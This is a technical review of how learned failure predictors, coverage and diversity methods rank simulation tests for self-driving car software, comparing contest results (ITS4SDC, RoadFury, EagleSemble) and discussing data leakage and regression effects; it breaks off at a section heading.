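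Rerunning only the tests whose results seem likely to vary takes fewer simulations. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise such tests from their settings and the result of one run. After each further run, they used a second classifier to decide whether to continue, up to ten runs. This took between 3,600 and 4,400 simulations, compared with 10,000 for running every test ten times. The method found worse violations than running each test once, though not quite as bad as those found with all ten runs.

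For a first check of a simulator, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run.

Rerunning a test can't correct an error that happens every time. In the CARLA scenario with the most variable results, a bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run, and only the number of recorded collisions varied, from zero to five. Ten runs would show that the collision count is unreliable, but a developer who looked only at the average wouldn't learn that the barrier wasn't solid.

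### Would the car fail in another simulator, or on a real road?

A second simulator can catch some errors that reruns miss. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that verdicts differ between simulators as well as between runs of the same one. It describes *digital siblings*, a method that combines the results of two simulators on the assumption that a verdict is more reliable when both agree.

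Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence if they share a flaw, such as tyres that grip too well. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the simulator that shows the failure may be the more accurate one. For example, BeamNG.tech models how a car's body bends, while CARLA treats it as rigid.

Even repeating a test in a second simulator can be difficult. When Birchler and others moved road tests from BeamNG.tech to CARLA for a 2024 study, their program used only the start and end points of each road segment, and CARLA placed the drive on one of its own city maps. If passing depends on the exact radius of a bend, the CARLA version is a different test.

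There is little evidence on how often a simulated failure would recur on a real car. SensoDat can't provide it, since all its drives are simulated. Simulated and real results may differ for many reasons, including sensor delays, play in the steering and unrealistic reflections in camera images. Simulation can also miss real faults, and developers find it hard to reproduce in simulation the ones they have seen in physical tests. A failure predictor trained on simulated labels learns what fails in the simulator, and reordering the tests doesn't show which of those failures would also happen on a real car.

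### Do people agree with the verdicts?

In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues asked 50 people, 37 of them from computer science, to rate simulated drives from very unsafe to very safe. The participants watched the drives in BeamNG.tech and CARLA, partly on a screen and partly through a virtual-reality headset. The researchers then compared the ratings with the out-of-bounds verdicts.

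People rated passing drives as safer, but the ratings overlapped a lot. A randomly chosen passing drive has a 0.66 probability of getting a better rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. The study reports the reverse probability, 0.34, as its effect size. The 0.66 is equivalent to an AUC, so the verdict separates drives that feel safe from drives that feel unsafe better than chance (0.5), but far from perfectly (1).

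One reason is that the verdict does not account for what else is on or near the road. Among failing drives, people rated those with obstacles as clearly less safe than those without, but the rule labels both as failures. One participant called a drive over the grass unsafe but not very unsafe, because there was nothing to hit. People also felt safer when they could control the car's speed.

Everybody in the study rated drives based on the same two roads, one with obstacles and one without, so it can't show how well people and the rule would agree over a varied test suite. The ratings also measure how safe the drives felt, which isn't the same as how safe they were.

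Two of the researchers' own examples are more troubling than the ratings. In one, a car ignores a speed bump and heads for solid posts at 50 km/h. In the other, a car drives through a red light. Both tests pass because the cars stay in their lanes. A model trained on these results would learn to rank such scenarios near the end, and a model that predicted the results more accurately would do so more reliably.

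## Does learned ranking find failures sooner than random order?

In simulated lane-keeping tests, learned ranking finds failures much sooner than random order. The best tools in two 2026 contests came close to a perfect order. However, at least two of those tools were trained on the public dataset that the test roads came from, so they would probably do worse on new roads. A 2025 contest gives a lower estimate, which may be more realistic. More than a third of the tests failed in each of the three contests, and there is much less evidence for test suites that include traffic or in which failures are rare.

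### The 2025 contest: picking tests that fail

For the ICST 2025 contest, Birchler and colleagues let each tool learn from 80% of the roads, and their results, in each of SensoDat's 36 collections. The tool then had to pick roads that would fail from the other 20%, about 181 roads per collection on average. The baseline program picked each road with a probability of one half.

| Tool | Tests picked | Share of picks that failed | Simulation time per failure | Share of all failures found (estimate) |
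|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 65 s | 78% |
| DRVN | 14 | 74% | 73 s | 15% |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 116 s | 55% |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 129 s | 35% |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 124 s | 45% |
| Random | 88 | 38% | 156 s | 48% |

The first three columns of figures are averages over the 36 suites. The last column is a rough calculation from them, based on about 70 failures in an average suite.

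ITS4SDC was clearly the best. It picked failing tests 2.1 times as often as random selection, and because 38% of the tests failed, even a perfect selector could reach only 2.6 times. ITS4SDC also beat the random baseline in every suite, with at least 69% of its picks failing compared with at most 56% of the baseline's.

Simulation time per failure fell slightly more, by a factor of 2.4, probably because failing tests are shorter. In the simulations Güllü and colleagues ran for their own study of ITS4SDC, the program stopped a drive as soon as the car left its lane.

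DRVN was nearly as accurate but picked far fewer tests. Its 14 picks included about ten failures, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss some 60 others. The small selection is partly deliberate, since DRVN drops roads that resemble ones it has already picked.

The other three tools beat chance by much less. For example, 47% of the tests that DETOUR selected failed. It took about a minute to train on each suite.

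A learned selector can also do worse than chance. Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2025*, describe a related contest with a single entry, a transformer by Prakash Aryan. According to *RoadGeom Transformer SDCTest at the SBFT 2025 Tool Competition*, only 19% of the tests it selected failed, and it took 218 seconds of simulation per failure. In the ICST contest, at least 22% of the random baseline's selections failed on every suite. The comparison is loose, because the two contests may have used different suites.

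### What did ITS4SDC learn from?

ITS4SDC took 0.30 seconds to initialise, and the random baseline, which learns nothing, took 0.27. The extra 0.03 seconds is too short for training on the roads that the organisers supplied, so the model must have been trained before the contest.

Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025) don't name the training data in their contest paper, *ITS4SDC at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, but they do in their longer study, where they mention that the model was also used in the contest. For that study, Güllü and colleagues generated 10,000 roads with Frenetic and drove them with the contest's settings: a top speed of 120 km/h, a moderate risk level and an out-of-bounds threshold of 0.5.

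In cross-validation on the 10,000 roads, about 83% of the roads that ITS4SDC flagged failed, and it flagged about 80% of all the failing roads. Its contest figures were almost as good, at 80% and roughly 78%, even though 13 of the 36 SensoDat collections came from a different generator, AmbieGen. If the contest version learned from the same 10,000 roads, this result is good evidence that such a model can handle new ones.

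Another result is hard to reconcile with this. When Güllü and colleagues tested the model on the separate collection of 3,559 roads, only about 50% of the roads it flagged failed, compared with 37% of all the roads. Those roads came from Frenetic too, and the car drove them with the same settings, so it would be odd for the model to work on roads from a new generator but not on new roads from the generator it was trained on.

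The papers don't establish whether the 3,559 roads are unusual or the contest version was trained on data more like SensoDat. The first explanation has some support, because SDC-Scissor's classifiers also did no better on those roads than always predicting a pass.

The choice of threshold probably matters less. Gullu, Shah and Pfahl report in *A Robust LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* that ITS4SDC is robust to changes in it. The earlier study suggests this is because moving the threshold anywhere between 20% and 100% of the car didn't change the labels. Apparently, a car that is more than 20% outside its lane usually slides off completely, while one that is less far out often recovers. The researchers expect accuracy to fall only with thresholds below 20%.

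### The 2026 contests: ranking whole suites

In the 2026 contest, the tools had to rank every test. Aryan and colleagues also drew roads at random from the whole of SensoDat instead of reusing the 36 known collections, which would have made the contest predictable. Each suite contained between 10 and 200 roads. The organisers grouped suites of equal length into samples and planned 400 samples for each tool. In each sample, a tool received one suite with its results as training data and ranked the roads in each of the others.

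The SBFT contest had one entry, ITEP4SDC, and the ICST contest had four more. The averages were:

| Tool | APFD | AUC (calculated) | Time to first fault | Time to last fault | Valid orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 0.80 | 0.99 | 52 s | 3,273 s | 100% |
| ITEP4SDC | 0.79 | 0.97 | 55 s | 3,016 s | 14% |
| EagleSemble | 0.78 | 0.96 | 46 s | 2,053 s | 14% |
| RTE4SDC | 0.77 | 0.94 | 48 s | 3,804 s | 100% |
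| KSERESNET | 0.62 | 0.70 | 78 s | 5,594 s | 100% |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 146 s | 5,781 s | 100% |

All five tools beat random order, four of them by a wide margin. Chance can't explain a gap of 0.3, because the APFD of random orders typically varied by about 0.05 from suite to suite within a sample. On average, RoadFury's worst suite in a sample scored 0.75, which is higher than the random baseline's best score of 0.62.

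With 39% of the tests failing, the highest possible APFD is about 0.81, so RoadFury's orders were nearly perfect. The small differences among the top four are harder to interpret. The ICST report by Aryan and colleagues repeats the SBFT figures for ITEP4SDC and the random baseline digit for digit, so the organisers evidently didn't run those two again. The newer tools may therefore have ranked different random suites. (They may also have ranked fewer. The SBFT design implies 41,600 suites per tool, which matches the number reported for ITEP4SDC, but EagleSemble received only 3,600. Aryan and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

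### A minute and a half at the start, forty minutes at the end

The best tools reached their first failure after about 50 seconds, compared with 146 seconds for random order. A SensoDat test takes roughly a minute, so random order needed two or three tests to find a failure, while the car almost always failed the first test the best tools selected.

An order can do much better than that only by starting with a failing road that happens to be short. The difference between EagleSemble's 46 seconds and RoadFury's 52 is therefore weak evidence of which tool ranks better, although the ICST report presents it as a finding.

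The time to the first failure matters most to engineers who stop testing when a test fails. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) assumes that engineers should stop at that point and fix their model before they continue, so it orders 224 tests for software updates and counts how many run before the first failure. On suites like those in the contests, a learned order would save such engineers about a minute and a half each time.

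The time saved is larger for the last failure. An average suite had 105 tests and took about 6,200 seconds to simulate. Random order reached the last failure close to the end, after 5,781 seconds. RoadFury reached it about halfway through, after 3,273 seconds, which is 42 minutes sooner. Even a perfect order would have to run 39% of the tests to reach the last failure.

But a developer would find it hard to save those 42 minutes, because nobody knows during a run whether the latest failure is the last one. A developer who stops halfway is trusting the model to be right about every remaining test.

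EagleSemble's and RoadFury's times to last fault aren't comparable, although EagleSemble's looks much better. The time grows with the length of the suite, and the report doesn't give the lengths of the suites that EagleSemble successfully ranked.

### Two tools usually returned no valid order

ITEP4SDC produced a valid order for 5,941 of its 41,600 suites, and EagleSemble for 521 of its 3,600. Aryan and colleagues left the other suites out of the averages. They don't know why ITEP4SDC failed so often and recommend investigating both tools further.

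How much this matters depends on why the tools failed. A software fault unrelated to the roads, such as a lost connection, would leave a fair sample of suites, so the scores would still be valid. If unusual roads made the tools fail, the remaining suites are probably easier than average, which would make the scores too high.

For a developer, a missing order is a cost in either case. Suppose the developer falls back on random order whenever the tool fails. With ITEP4SDC, the average APFD would then be

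0.143 × 0.79 + 0.857 × 0.50 = 0.54

EagleSemble also comes out at 0.54. On that basis, both tools are worse than KSERESNET, which scored only 0.62 but ranked every suite. Only RoadFury and RTE4SDC combined high scores with reliable output.

### The tools had already seen many of the test roads

A failure predictor is only useful on tests whose results nobody knows yet. The 2026 contests didn't properly check how well predictors work on such tests, because the organisers drew the suites from the whole of SensoDat, which anyone can download with its results.

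Aquilino and colleagues trained EagleSemble on 90% of SensoDat, so a random suite of 100 roads would contain about 90 whose results the model had been trained on. Gullu and colleagues also trained ITEP4SDC on SensoDat and don't mention keeping any roads back.

Prakash, Birchler and colleagues show in *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition* that the contest software sends each tool the road points and an ID for every test. A program with no model could use these to look up the published results, put the failing roads first and score the maximum, about 0.81. RoadFury scored 0.80. Nothing suggests that any team entered such a program, but a neural network that trains long enough on the same roads can memorise many of the results, with much the same effect.

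EagleSemble's own evaluation has the same weakness. Aquilino and colleagues set aside 10% of SensoDat for testing, which is about 3,260 roads, but their comparison with random order used 6,675. At least half of those roads must have come from the training set. The APFD was 0.794, against 0.502 for random order. (The time to first fault improved only from 9.0 to 7.6. If the researchers ranked all 6,675 roads as one suite, both orders may simply have started with a failing road.)

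It is less clear what data the other three tools learned from. Aryan and colleagues describe RTE4SDC's model as pre-trained but don't name the data, and they don't say what RoadFury or KSERESNET learned from. Each tool received a training suite of at most 200 roads. RoadFury seems unlikely to have learned a nearly perfect ranking from so few, given that ITS4SDC reached an accuracy of 0.87 with 9,000. RoadFury's model was probably trained beforehand, and SensoDat would have been the obvious dataset to use, but that is a guess.

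KSERESNET may have scored low because its model is weaker, or because it was the only tool that hadn't seen the test roads. In the second case, its 0.62 would be the most realistic estimate in the table of performance on new roads.

The way the organisers mixed the suites is another reason for suspicion. Tests within one SensoDat collection share the same driving settings and the same oracle, but the 2026 suites combine roads from all 36 collections. If the settings differ between collections, two similar roads can have different results for reasons that aren't recorded in the road points. A model that had memorised individual roads would still get those pairs right, while one that had learned only general rules about bends and straights would get some of them wrong.

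Training and test data had already overlapped in the 2025 contest, where Bartlett and colleagues entered DRVN after training it on SensoDat, the same data the contest used for testing. DRVN still didn't win, but its score is hard to compare with the others because it also selects for varied roads.

### What would the tools score on new roads?

ITS4SDC's 2025 result allows a rough estimate of APFD, if its model was trained on the separate 10,000 roads. In the contest, it flagged about 78% of the failing roads and 12% of the passing ones. Running the flagged roads first and then the rest, with each group in random order, would give an AUC of about 0.83. With 39% of the tests failing, that corresponds to an APFD of about 0.70.

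The same calculation for the other tests of ITS4SDC shows how much depends on the roads:

| Roads used for training | Roads used for testing | AUC | APFD if 39% of tests fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths of the 10,000 | The remaining tenth | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Not named, possibly the 10,000 | SensoDat, 2025 contest | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| All 10,000 | The separate 3,559 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

These figures may slightly understate ITS4SDC's performance because they use only its yes-or-no answers. Sorting the roads by the model's full scores would probably place the failures earlier. That could explain part of the gap between its 0.70 and the 0.79 of its successor, ITEP4SDC, and training on the test roads could explain the rest.

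A learned order of new roads seems to score between 0.57 and the high 0.70s, compared with 0.50 for random order and 0.81 for a perfect order. This wide range comes from a single simulator and a single car.

A better contest would let the tools train on roads from one generator, such as Frenetic, and test them on roads from another, such as AmbieGen. If the test roads are instead held back at random, some may have near-copies in the training set. Güllü and colleagues list roads from other generators as future work, and Aquilino and colleagues list other driving software. The organisers plan to add trees, buildings and changes in the environment.

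### When few tests fail

Because 39% of SensoDat's tests fail, the contest results can't show how well the tools would work on mature software, where failures are rarer. Learned ranking may have a larger advantage there, since random order finds failures quickly when so many tests fail.

If ITS4SDC flagged failing and passing roads at the same rates as in the 2025 contest, then in a suite of 10,000 one-minute tests with only ten failures, it would flag about eight of the failing roads and 1,200 of the passing ones. A developer who ran the flagged roads in random order would expect the first failure at about position 134, after a little over two hours on one machine. Running the whole suite in random order, they would expect it at about position 909, after 15 hours. In the contest, flagged roads failed roughly twice as often as randomly chosen ones. In this suite, the model would lead to the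 first failure almost seven times sooner, though fewer than 1% of the flagged roads would fail.

Nobody has shown that the rates would stay the same. They could improve, since many passing roads in SensoDat are probably near misses and ordinary roads should be easier to recognise as safe. But they could get much worse once developers have fixed the obvious problem of taking sharp bends too fast, because the remaining failures may have causes that are hard to infer from the shape of the road.

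The few experiments with rarer failures give mixed results. SDC-Scissor needed 42% fewer tests than random selection when 5% of the roads caused failures and 21% fewer when 70% did, which is consistent with a model helping more when failures are rarer. In Waymo's 2024 experiment, where only 1% of the segments counted as failures, a model trained on the current planner's results beat chance, but difficulty scores from earlier planners hardly did.

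### Comparisons in traffic

Waymo's experiment, which used real traffic situations, is also the closest thing to an industrial comparison. Academic work on traffic adds a little more evidence. The Foresee study by Naziri, Stocco and colleagues compares random choice with SelfOracle, which flags moments with unusual camera images.

The benefit of learning depended on the driving software. Going by the published percentages, the failure rate was about 99% higher with SelfOracle than with random choice for InterFuser, but only 13% higher for Transfuser. Unusual images seem to predict failure well for InterFuser but poorly for Transfuser.

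Foresee needs no training, and its margin over random choice also shrank when the driving software changed, from 187% for InterFuser to 37% for Transfuser.

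## Does learned ranking beat orders based on coverage, diversity or search?

There is no direct answer yet, because none of the driving studies described here compared a trained failure predictor with an order based on coverage, diversity or search on the same tests. Most of the evidence for learned ranking comes from comparisons with random order, which is a weak baseline. On two sets of roads where a rough comparison is possible, a search-based order with no training on failures found failures much sooner than a simple learned predictor probably would have. The top of a learned ranking may also contain many failures with the same cause, which coverage and diversity could correct.

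### Varied and quick roads first

SDC-Prioritizer, the genetic-algorithm tool by Birchler and colleagues, uses the same kind of 16 road features as SDC-Scissor, plus the time each test took in an earlier run. Some of the features overlap, so the researchers compressed them into ten numbers that keep 98% of the variation. They measured the difference between two roads as the straight-line distance between their lists of ten numbers.

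The better of the tool's two versions gives every order two scores:

diversity = Σ distance(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁) / i

cost = Σ time(tᵢ) / i

Here tᵢ is the test at position i. Dividing by i gives the early tests the most weight, so a good order starts with roads that differ from each other and are quick to simulate. A genetic algorithm improves 100 orders over 4,000 rounds. It ends with a set of orders in which none is better than another on both scores, and the tool picks one from the middle of that set.

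The diversity score compares each road only with the one just before it, so an order that alternated between hairpins and long straights would score well even if it left every other type of road until last.

Birchler and colleagues compared this version with three alternatives. One was random order. Another was a genetic algorithm that combines diversity and cost into a single score. The third was a *greedy* order, which repeatedly adds the road with the greatest average distance from those already chosen, divided by its running time. Averaged over three datasets, the two-score version reached an APFDC of about 0.83, the greedy order 0.80, the single-score version 0.77 and random order 0.50. (The paper puts the lead over random order at 25.5 points, but its other averages imply about 33.)

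The difference is easier to see in the number of failures found in the first fifth of the testing time:

| Driving software | All failures | Random | Single score | Greedy | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, cautious | 312 | 87 | 176 | 203 | 234 |
| Driver.AI | 1,045 | 225 | 719 | 760 | 845 |

The table leaves out the third dataset, for BeamNG.AI's moderate setting, because its published counts are inconsistent. A random order should find about 500 of its 2,543 failures in a fifth of the time, but the paper reports 154.

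The search took about 12 minutes on average, or 0.38% to 0.45% of the time needed to run the tests. The greedy order took about a fifth as long to compute and came close to the best result, so most of the benefit can be had without the genetic algorithm.

### How much of the gain comes from short tests?

Running short tests first raises APFDC even if test length is unrelated to failure. Suppose half the tests in a suite take one minute each and the other half take three. Running the short ones first completes half the tests in a quarter of the total time. If short and long tests fail equally often, this order has an average APFDC of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for random order.

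The saving is real, but it isn't evidence that diversity finds failures. Birchler and colleagues didn't include a plain shortest-first order, so their results don't separate the effect of diversity from that of running short tests first. The most diverse orders, which also scored worst on execution time, had the lowest APFDC. The best orders balanced diversity and execution time.

Short tests may also have failed more often. For Driver.AI, the tool found 81% of the failures in a fifth of the time. If neither running time nor diversity were related to failure, it would have had to run about 81% of all the tests in that time to find so many. This could be because drives ended early when the car left its lane, in which case the old running times would reveal many of the old results. But Birchler and colleagues attribute running time to the length of the road and how demanding it was to render,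 which suggests that the drives continued.

### A rough comparison on the same roads

In their 2022 study, the researchers used the same two datasets for their learned selector, SDC-Scissor. Its documentation, *A Tool for Cost-effective Simulation-based Test Selection in Self-driving Cars Software*, shows that both tools are in one code repository, but the published results don't compare them directly.

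Based on the precision figures from 2022, if the roads flagged by logistic regression were run in random order, the first fifth of the tests would find an estimated quarter of Driver.AI's failures and about a third of those of the cautious BeamNG.AI. SDC-Prioritizer found 81% and 75% of failures, respectively, in the first fifth of the time.

This comparison is unfair to the predictor. It uses only yes-or-no predictions, although sorting by the full scores would probably do better. SDC-Prioritizer also had running times from earlier drives, which the predictor lacked. Still, the gap is large enough that a developer shouldn't assume a trained model will beat a simple order based on variety and running time.

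SDC-Scissor is also a weak representative of learned ranking. ITS4SDC and the transformers from the 2026 contests might have done much better on these roads, but the contests' only baseline was random order. A greedy diversity order on the same SensoDat suites would be easy to add.

### SPECTRE: reusing the results of an older version

For traffic, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Search-Based Selection and Prioritization of Test Scenarios for Autonomous Driving Systems*, present SPECTRE. It chooses and orders scenarios for a new version of the driving software, using four values from runs of an older version:

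- *Collision* records whether the older version hit something.
- *Collision probability* measures how far the car came inside its safe distance. If the safe distance was 20 metres and the car came within 5, the value is (20 − 5)/20 = 0.75.
- *Demand* counts how many properties of the scenario are in the difficult part of their range, such as high speed or heavy rain.
- *Diversity* measures how much the scenario differs from the others.

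Demand is similar to Waymo's difficulty score, except that researchers set the rules by hand instead of training a model.

SPECTRE searches for a diverse set of scenarios with many collisions, near-collisions and demanding situations, and puts the scenarios with the highest values first. Lu and colleagues tested it on 60,000 scenarios from Baidu's Apollo 5.0 driving software, each described by 19 properties. They compared five search algorithms, using each to select sets of 1,000 to 8,000 scenarios. IBEA did best overall, taking about 18 minutes to choose 1,000 scenarios and just over two hours to choose 8,000.

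But "best" here means closest to the best trade-offs found between SPECTRE's own objectives. Lu and colleagues didn't run the chosen scenarios on a newer version of Apollo, so the experiment doesn't show whether SPECTRE finds new failures sooner than random order.

It's also unclear how much of the task needs a search. Once the scenarios have been chosen, sorting them by the equally weighted sum of their four values gives the best order under SPECTRE's formula. The search matters for choosing the set, because a set's diversity depends on which scenarios it combines.

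SPECTRE uses past failures but doesn't learn a general rule from them, so it needs an earlier result for every scenario it ranks. A trained predictor can also score scenarios that no version of the system has driven.

### STRaP: removing the boring parts of a recording

Much of a recorded drive is repetitive, so developers don't need to replay all of it. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng et al., 2022) gives the example of a car that stays in the same highway lane for ten minutes. Its method, STRaP, is for systems made of several connected modules rather than one neural network.

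STRaP describes every frame of a recording by a list of features. Two examples in *Testing and Debugging Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles in Near-Collision Traffic Scenarios* (Zhang, 2025) are the traffic light and whether a pedestrian is crossing the road. The method cuts the recording into segments of similar frames and removes redundant segments. It orders the rest by coverage and rarity, so a few seconds with a crossing pedestrian could come before another stretch of lane keeping.

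STRaP doesn't need data on past failures, but the rare scenes it favours aren't necessarily difficult. A car may handle an unusual junction safely and fail in ordinary traffic because of a small timing error.

The method's code, ITSEG-MQ's *STRAP*, includes a script that adds *mutants*, small faults planted on purpose, to Apollo. Researchers know which fault is present in each run, so they can count how many distinct faults a test order reveals. Driving data such as SensoDat doesn't allow this.

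### Coverage-guided selection: one road for each kind of bend

The most detailed coverage-based method for roads comes from Ali, Stocco and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems*. It assumes that a road is worth driving early if it contains a kind of bend, or a kind of driving behaviour, that the other roads don't. The method has five steps:

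1. A program divides each road into straights, left bends and right bends. A section counts as a bend if its radius is below about 67 metres, and sections shorter than 10 metres join their neighbours.
2. The program compares the shapes of the bends. If a short bend matches part of a longer one, it counts as similar, because driving the longer bend also tests the shorter one.
3. It compares how the car drove each section in an earlier run. The four measures are the variation in speed, steering and turning rate, and the average distance from the centre of the lane.
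4. A clustering algorithm groups sections that are similar in both shape and driving behaviour. From each group, the program picks up to three representatives, with low, medium and high curvature.
5. The program selects a small set of roads that together contain all the representatives. These roads run first and the others follow.

Within both sets, the order depends on a score:

score = 0.5 × complexity + 0.5 × difficulty + 0.25 if the road failed before

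Complexity depends on the road's shape, and difficulty averages the four driving measures over the road. A road with a complexity of 0.6 and a difficulty of 0.4 scores 0.5. If it failed before, it scores 0.75 and is tested before a road in the same set that passed and has a complexity and difficulty of 0.7.

No part of this method learns to predict failure. The clustering doesn't use pass or fail labels, and the researchers chose the weights by hand.

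Ali and colleagues used all 32,580 SensoDat roads, converted for the Udacity simulator. The car was driven by DAVE-2, a neural network that learned to steer from camera images by imitating people. A test failed if the car left the road. DAVE-2 failed on only 345 roads, or 1.1%, although the BeamNG.tech driver had failed on 39% of the original versions. This is one of the few studies in which failures were rare.

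| Road generator | Share of roads selected | Share of failures on those roads | Failures compared with a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 19% | 79% | 4 times as many |
| Frenetic | 3.7% | 61% | 17 times as many |
| FreneticV | 3.3% | 82% | 25 times as many |

The percentages of failures are averages over the suites. Across all suites, the selected roads contained 73% of the failures. The abstract gives 79%, which matches the result for the AmbieGen roads alone. APFD ranged from 0.82 to 0.97.

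The paper also reports that the order finds failures up to 95 times sooner than random order. That figure is for the first ten tests, which included every failure in the best suites. Ten random tests out of about 950 would include roughly 1% of the failures.

Some of the published baselines are wrong. The paper reports that a random selection of 147 out of 973 roads found 0.17% of the failures, but the expected share is 15%. It also reports an APFD of 0.2 for random order, although random orders average 0.5. For three suites, it reports that the first ten tests found a larger share of the failures than the whole selected set, which is impossible because the set includes those ten tests.

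### Were the failures already known?

A more serious problem is that the method seems to rank roads using the same results it is evaluated on. It gives extra points to roads that failed before, and it measures difficulty from earlier drives by the same model. If the car left the road in one of those drives, its distance from the centre of the lane would also have been large. The evaluation appears to count failures from those same drives, rather than from a later version of DAVE-2.

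In that case, the much simpler rule of running last time's failures first would put every failure at the top and score an APFD of about 0.995, compared with an average of 0.92 for the coverage-guided order. The high APFD is therefore weak evidence that the coverage-guided order helps find unknown failures.

In the doctoral thesis *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Qurban Ali acknowledges the risk of circularity and describes a fairer check. The clustering used driving data from a different neural network, Chauffeur, and the selected roads still contained about 70% of DAVE-2's failures. The choice of representatives also doesn't use the bonus for past failures. The selection result is therefore more convincing than the ranking result.

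The method also needs a complete first run to collect the driving data. Ali estimates that a full run takes more than 100 hours and that each later, reduced run takes about 90 hours less. For a system with no earlier drives, the method can use road shape alone, but that worked much less well.

### A hundred failures from five causes

The main objection to ranking by predicted failure is that a model trained on past failures will favour the kinds of test that failed most often. If one steering fault makes the car fail on sixty similar roads, all sixty may come first. This order scores well on the number of failing tests found, but the developer learns little after the first few.

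Suppose a suite contains 1,000 roads of 50 kinds, and 100 of the roads fail. There are five causes, and each makes the car fail on every road of one particular kind. The other 45 kinds have 20 roads each, and the car passes on all of them. A failure predictor recognises the three common causes but not the two rare ones:

| Cause | Failing roads | Positions in the predicted order |
|---|---|---|
| Braking too late for a sharp bend | 60 | 1–60 |
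| Cutting the corner on a wide bend | 25 | 61–85 |
| Overcorrecting in an S-bend | 10 | 86–95 |
| Drifting outwards on a very long bend | 4 | 396–399 |
| Steering the wrong way at the start | 1 | 800 |

A coverage-based order would instead run one road of each kind, then a second road of each kind, and so on. A combined order could also start with one road of each kind, putting those with the highest predicted scores first, and then run everything else in the predicted order. The results depend on what counts as a fault:

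| Order | Causes found in the first 50 tests | APFD, counting failing tests | APFD, counting causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure | 1 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Random (average) | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Coverage | 5 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Combined | 5 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

If we count failing tests, the predicted order is the best and the coverage-based order is worse than random. The coverage-based order scores badly because it leaves most of the sixty similar failures until the end, which is what it should do if they are copies. If we count causes instead, the predicted order is the worst of the four, behind even random order.

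The example favours coverage because the kinds of road match the causes exactly. In practice, a developer doesn't know the causes in advance, so has to group roads by something visible, such as the shape of their bends. If the one road with the rarest fault looked like twenty harmless ones, a coverage-based order would probably miss it in the first round.

Repeated failures can also be useful. Sixty failures on similar roads show that a fault is widespread, and comparing them may help an engineer find the fault. If the engineer stops at the first failure to fix it, the repeats don't matter until the next run.

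Most results for driving tests, including those for SDC-Prioritizer and the coverage-guided method, count failing roads, which may understate the value of methods designed to avoid repetition. The coverage-guided selection left out 27% of DAVE-2's failures on average. Leaving them out was right if they repeated failures in the selected set, but if they had other causes, a developer who ran only the selected roads would miss those faults. The published counts don't show whether the omitted failures were repeats.

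### Does combining prediction and diversity work in practice?

In the example, the combined order lowers APFD on failing tests by only 0.03 and finds all five causes within 40 tests. The evidence from real experiments is less direct.

The closest comparison in driving is in Ali's thesis, which tests the coverage-guided method with road shape alone, driving behaviour alone, and both together. On the AmbieGen roads, clustering by shape selected about 170 roads per suite, which contained 18% of DAVE-2's failures. Since 170 roads are also about 18% of a suite, this was no better than choosing at random. Using behaviour alone, the method found less than 22% of the failures. Using both, it selected 185 roads and found 82%.

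This result strongly supports combining the two types of information, but such a big jump is hard to explain. The share of failures rose from 18% to 82% with only 15 more roads per suite, although neither type of information had much effect alone. The experiment also combines shape with past behaviour rather than a trained predictor with diversity, and it counts failing roads instead of distinct causes of failure.

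DRVN, from the 2025 contest, combines a trained predictor with a diversity filter. The tests it selected failed almost as often as those selected by ITS4SDC, which uses prediction alone, so adding diversity doesn't have to lower the failure rate much. But the two tools also use different models, and the failure rate doesn't show whether DRVN's varied roads revealed more causes of failure.

Researchers could run a better test by adding several known faults to the driving software. They could train a predictor on results from some of those faults, then rank the same test suite by prediction, by diversity and by both. Measuring how soon each order reveals the remaining faults would compare the methods directly. It would also show whether a predictor trained on familiar faults gives a low rank to scenarios that reveal unfamiliar ones.

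## Does a ranking still work after the system under test changes?

A ranking usually gets worse when the driving software changes. It is least reliable for faults that the change introduced, which are the ones regression testing is meant to find. Old results still help with scenarios that are hard for almost any driving system. To find the new faults, developers can run some tests on the new version, retrain the failure predictor on the results and re-rank the remaining tests. Several experiments support this approach, but hardly any use successive versions of real driving software.

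### Old failures and new ones

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* compares eight autopilots. All eight shared one type of failure, which each showed in at least two types of scenario. Another failure, taking the wrong route through an intersection, depended on the autopilot. The LGSVL autopilot did this at traffic lights from all four starting situations tested, while LMDrive did it at yield signs from one of two. A predictor trained on the other autopilots could have learned to predict the shared failure, but there would have been little basis in its training data for flagging traffic lights for LGSVL.

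With ordinary software, testers can often work out which tests a change affects. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, explains that this assumes changes have local effects, which is not true of autonomous systems. For example, a slightly different estimate of the distance to a bend can change a car's speed, and so everything it does afterwards.

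Suppose developers rewrite a car's braking and steering. The new version brakes earlier for bends, which fixes one failure, but it starts to weave after a long time at top speed. A predictor trained on the old version gives these scores:

| Test | Road | Score | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sharp bend after a straight | 0.92 | Fails | Passes |
| B | Hairpin after a straight | 0.88 | Fails | Fails |
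| C | Two sharp bends in a row | 0.45 | Passes | Passes |
| D | Sharp bend near the start | 0.30 | Passes | Passes |
| E | Gentle bend | 0.12 | Passes | Passes |
| F | Very long straight | 0.03 | Passes | Fails |

This order is the best possible for the old version, with an APFD of 0.83. For the new version it scores 0.42, which is worse than the 0.5 average for a random order. The test that exposes the new fault comes last because the old version was safe on long straights, and a more accurate predictor of the old version would put that test last even more reliably.

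### What happens when the driver changes

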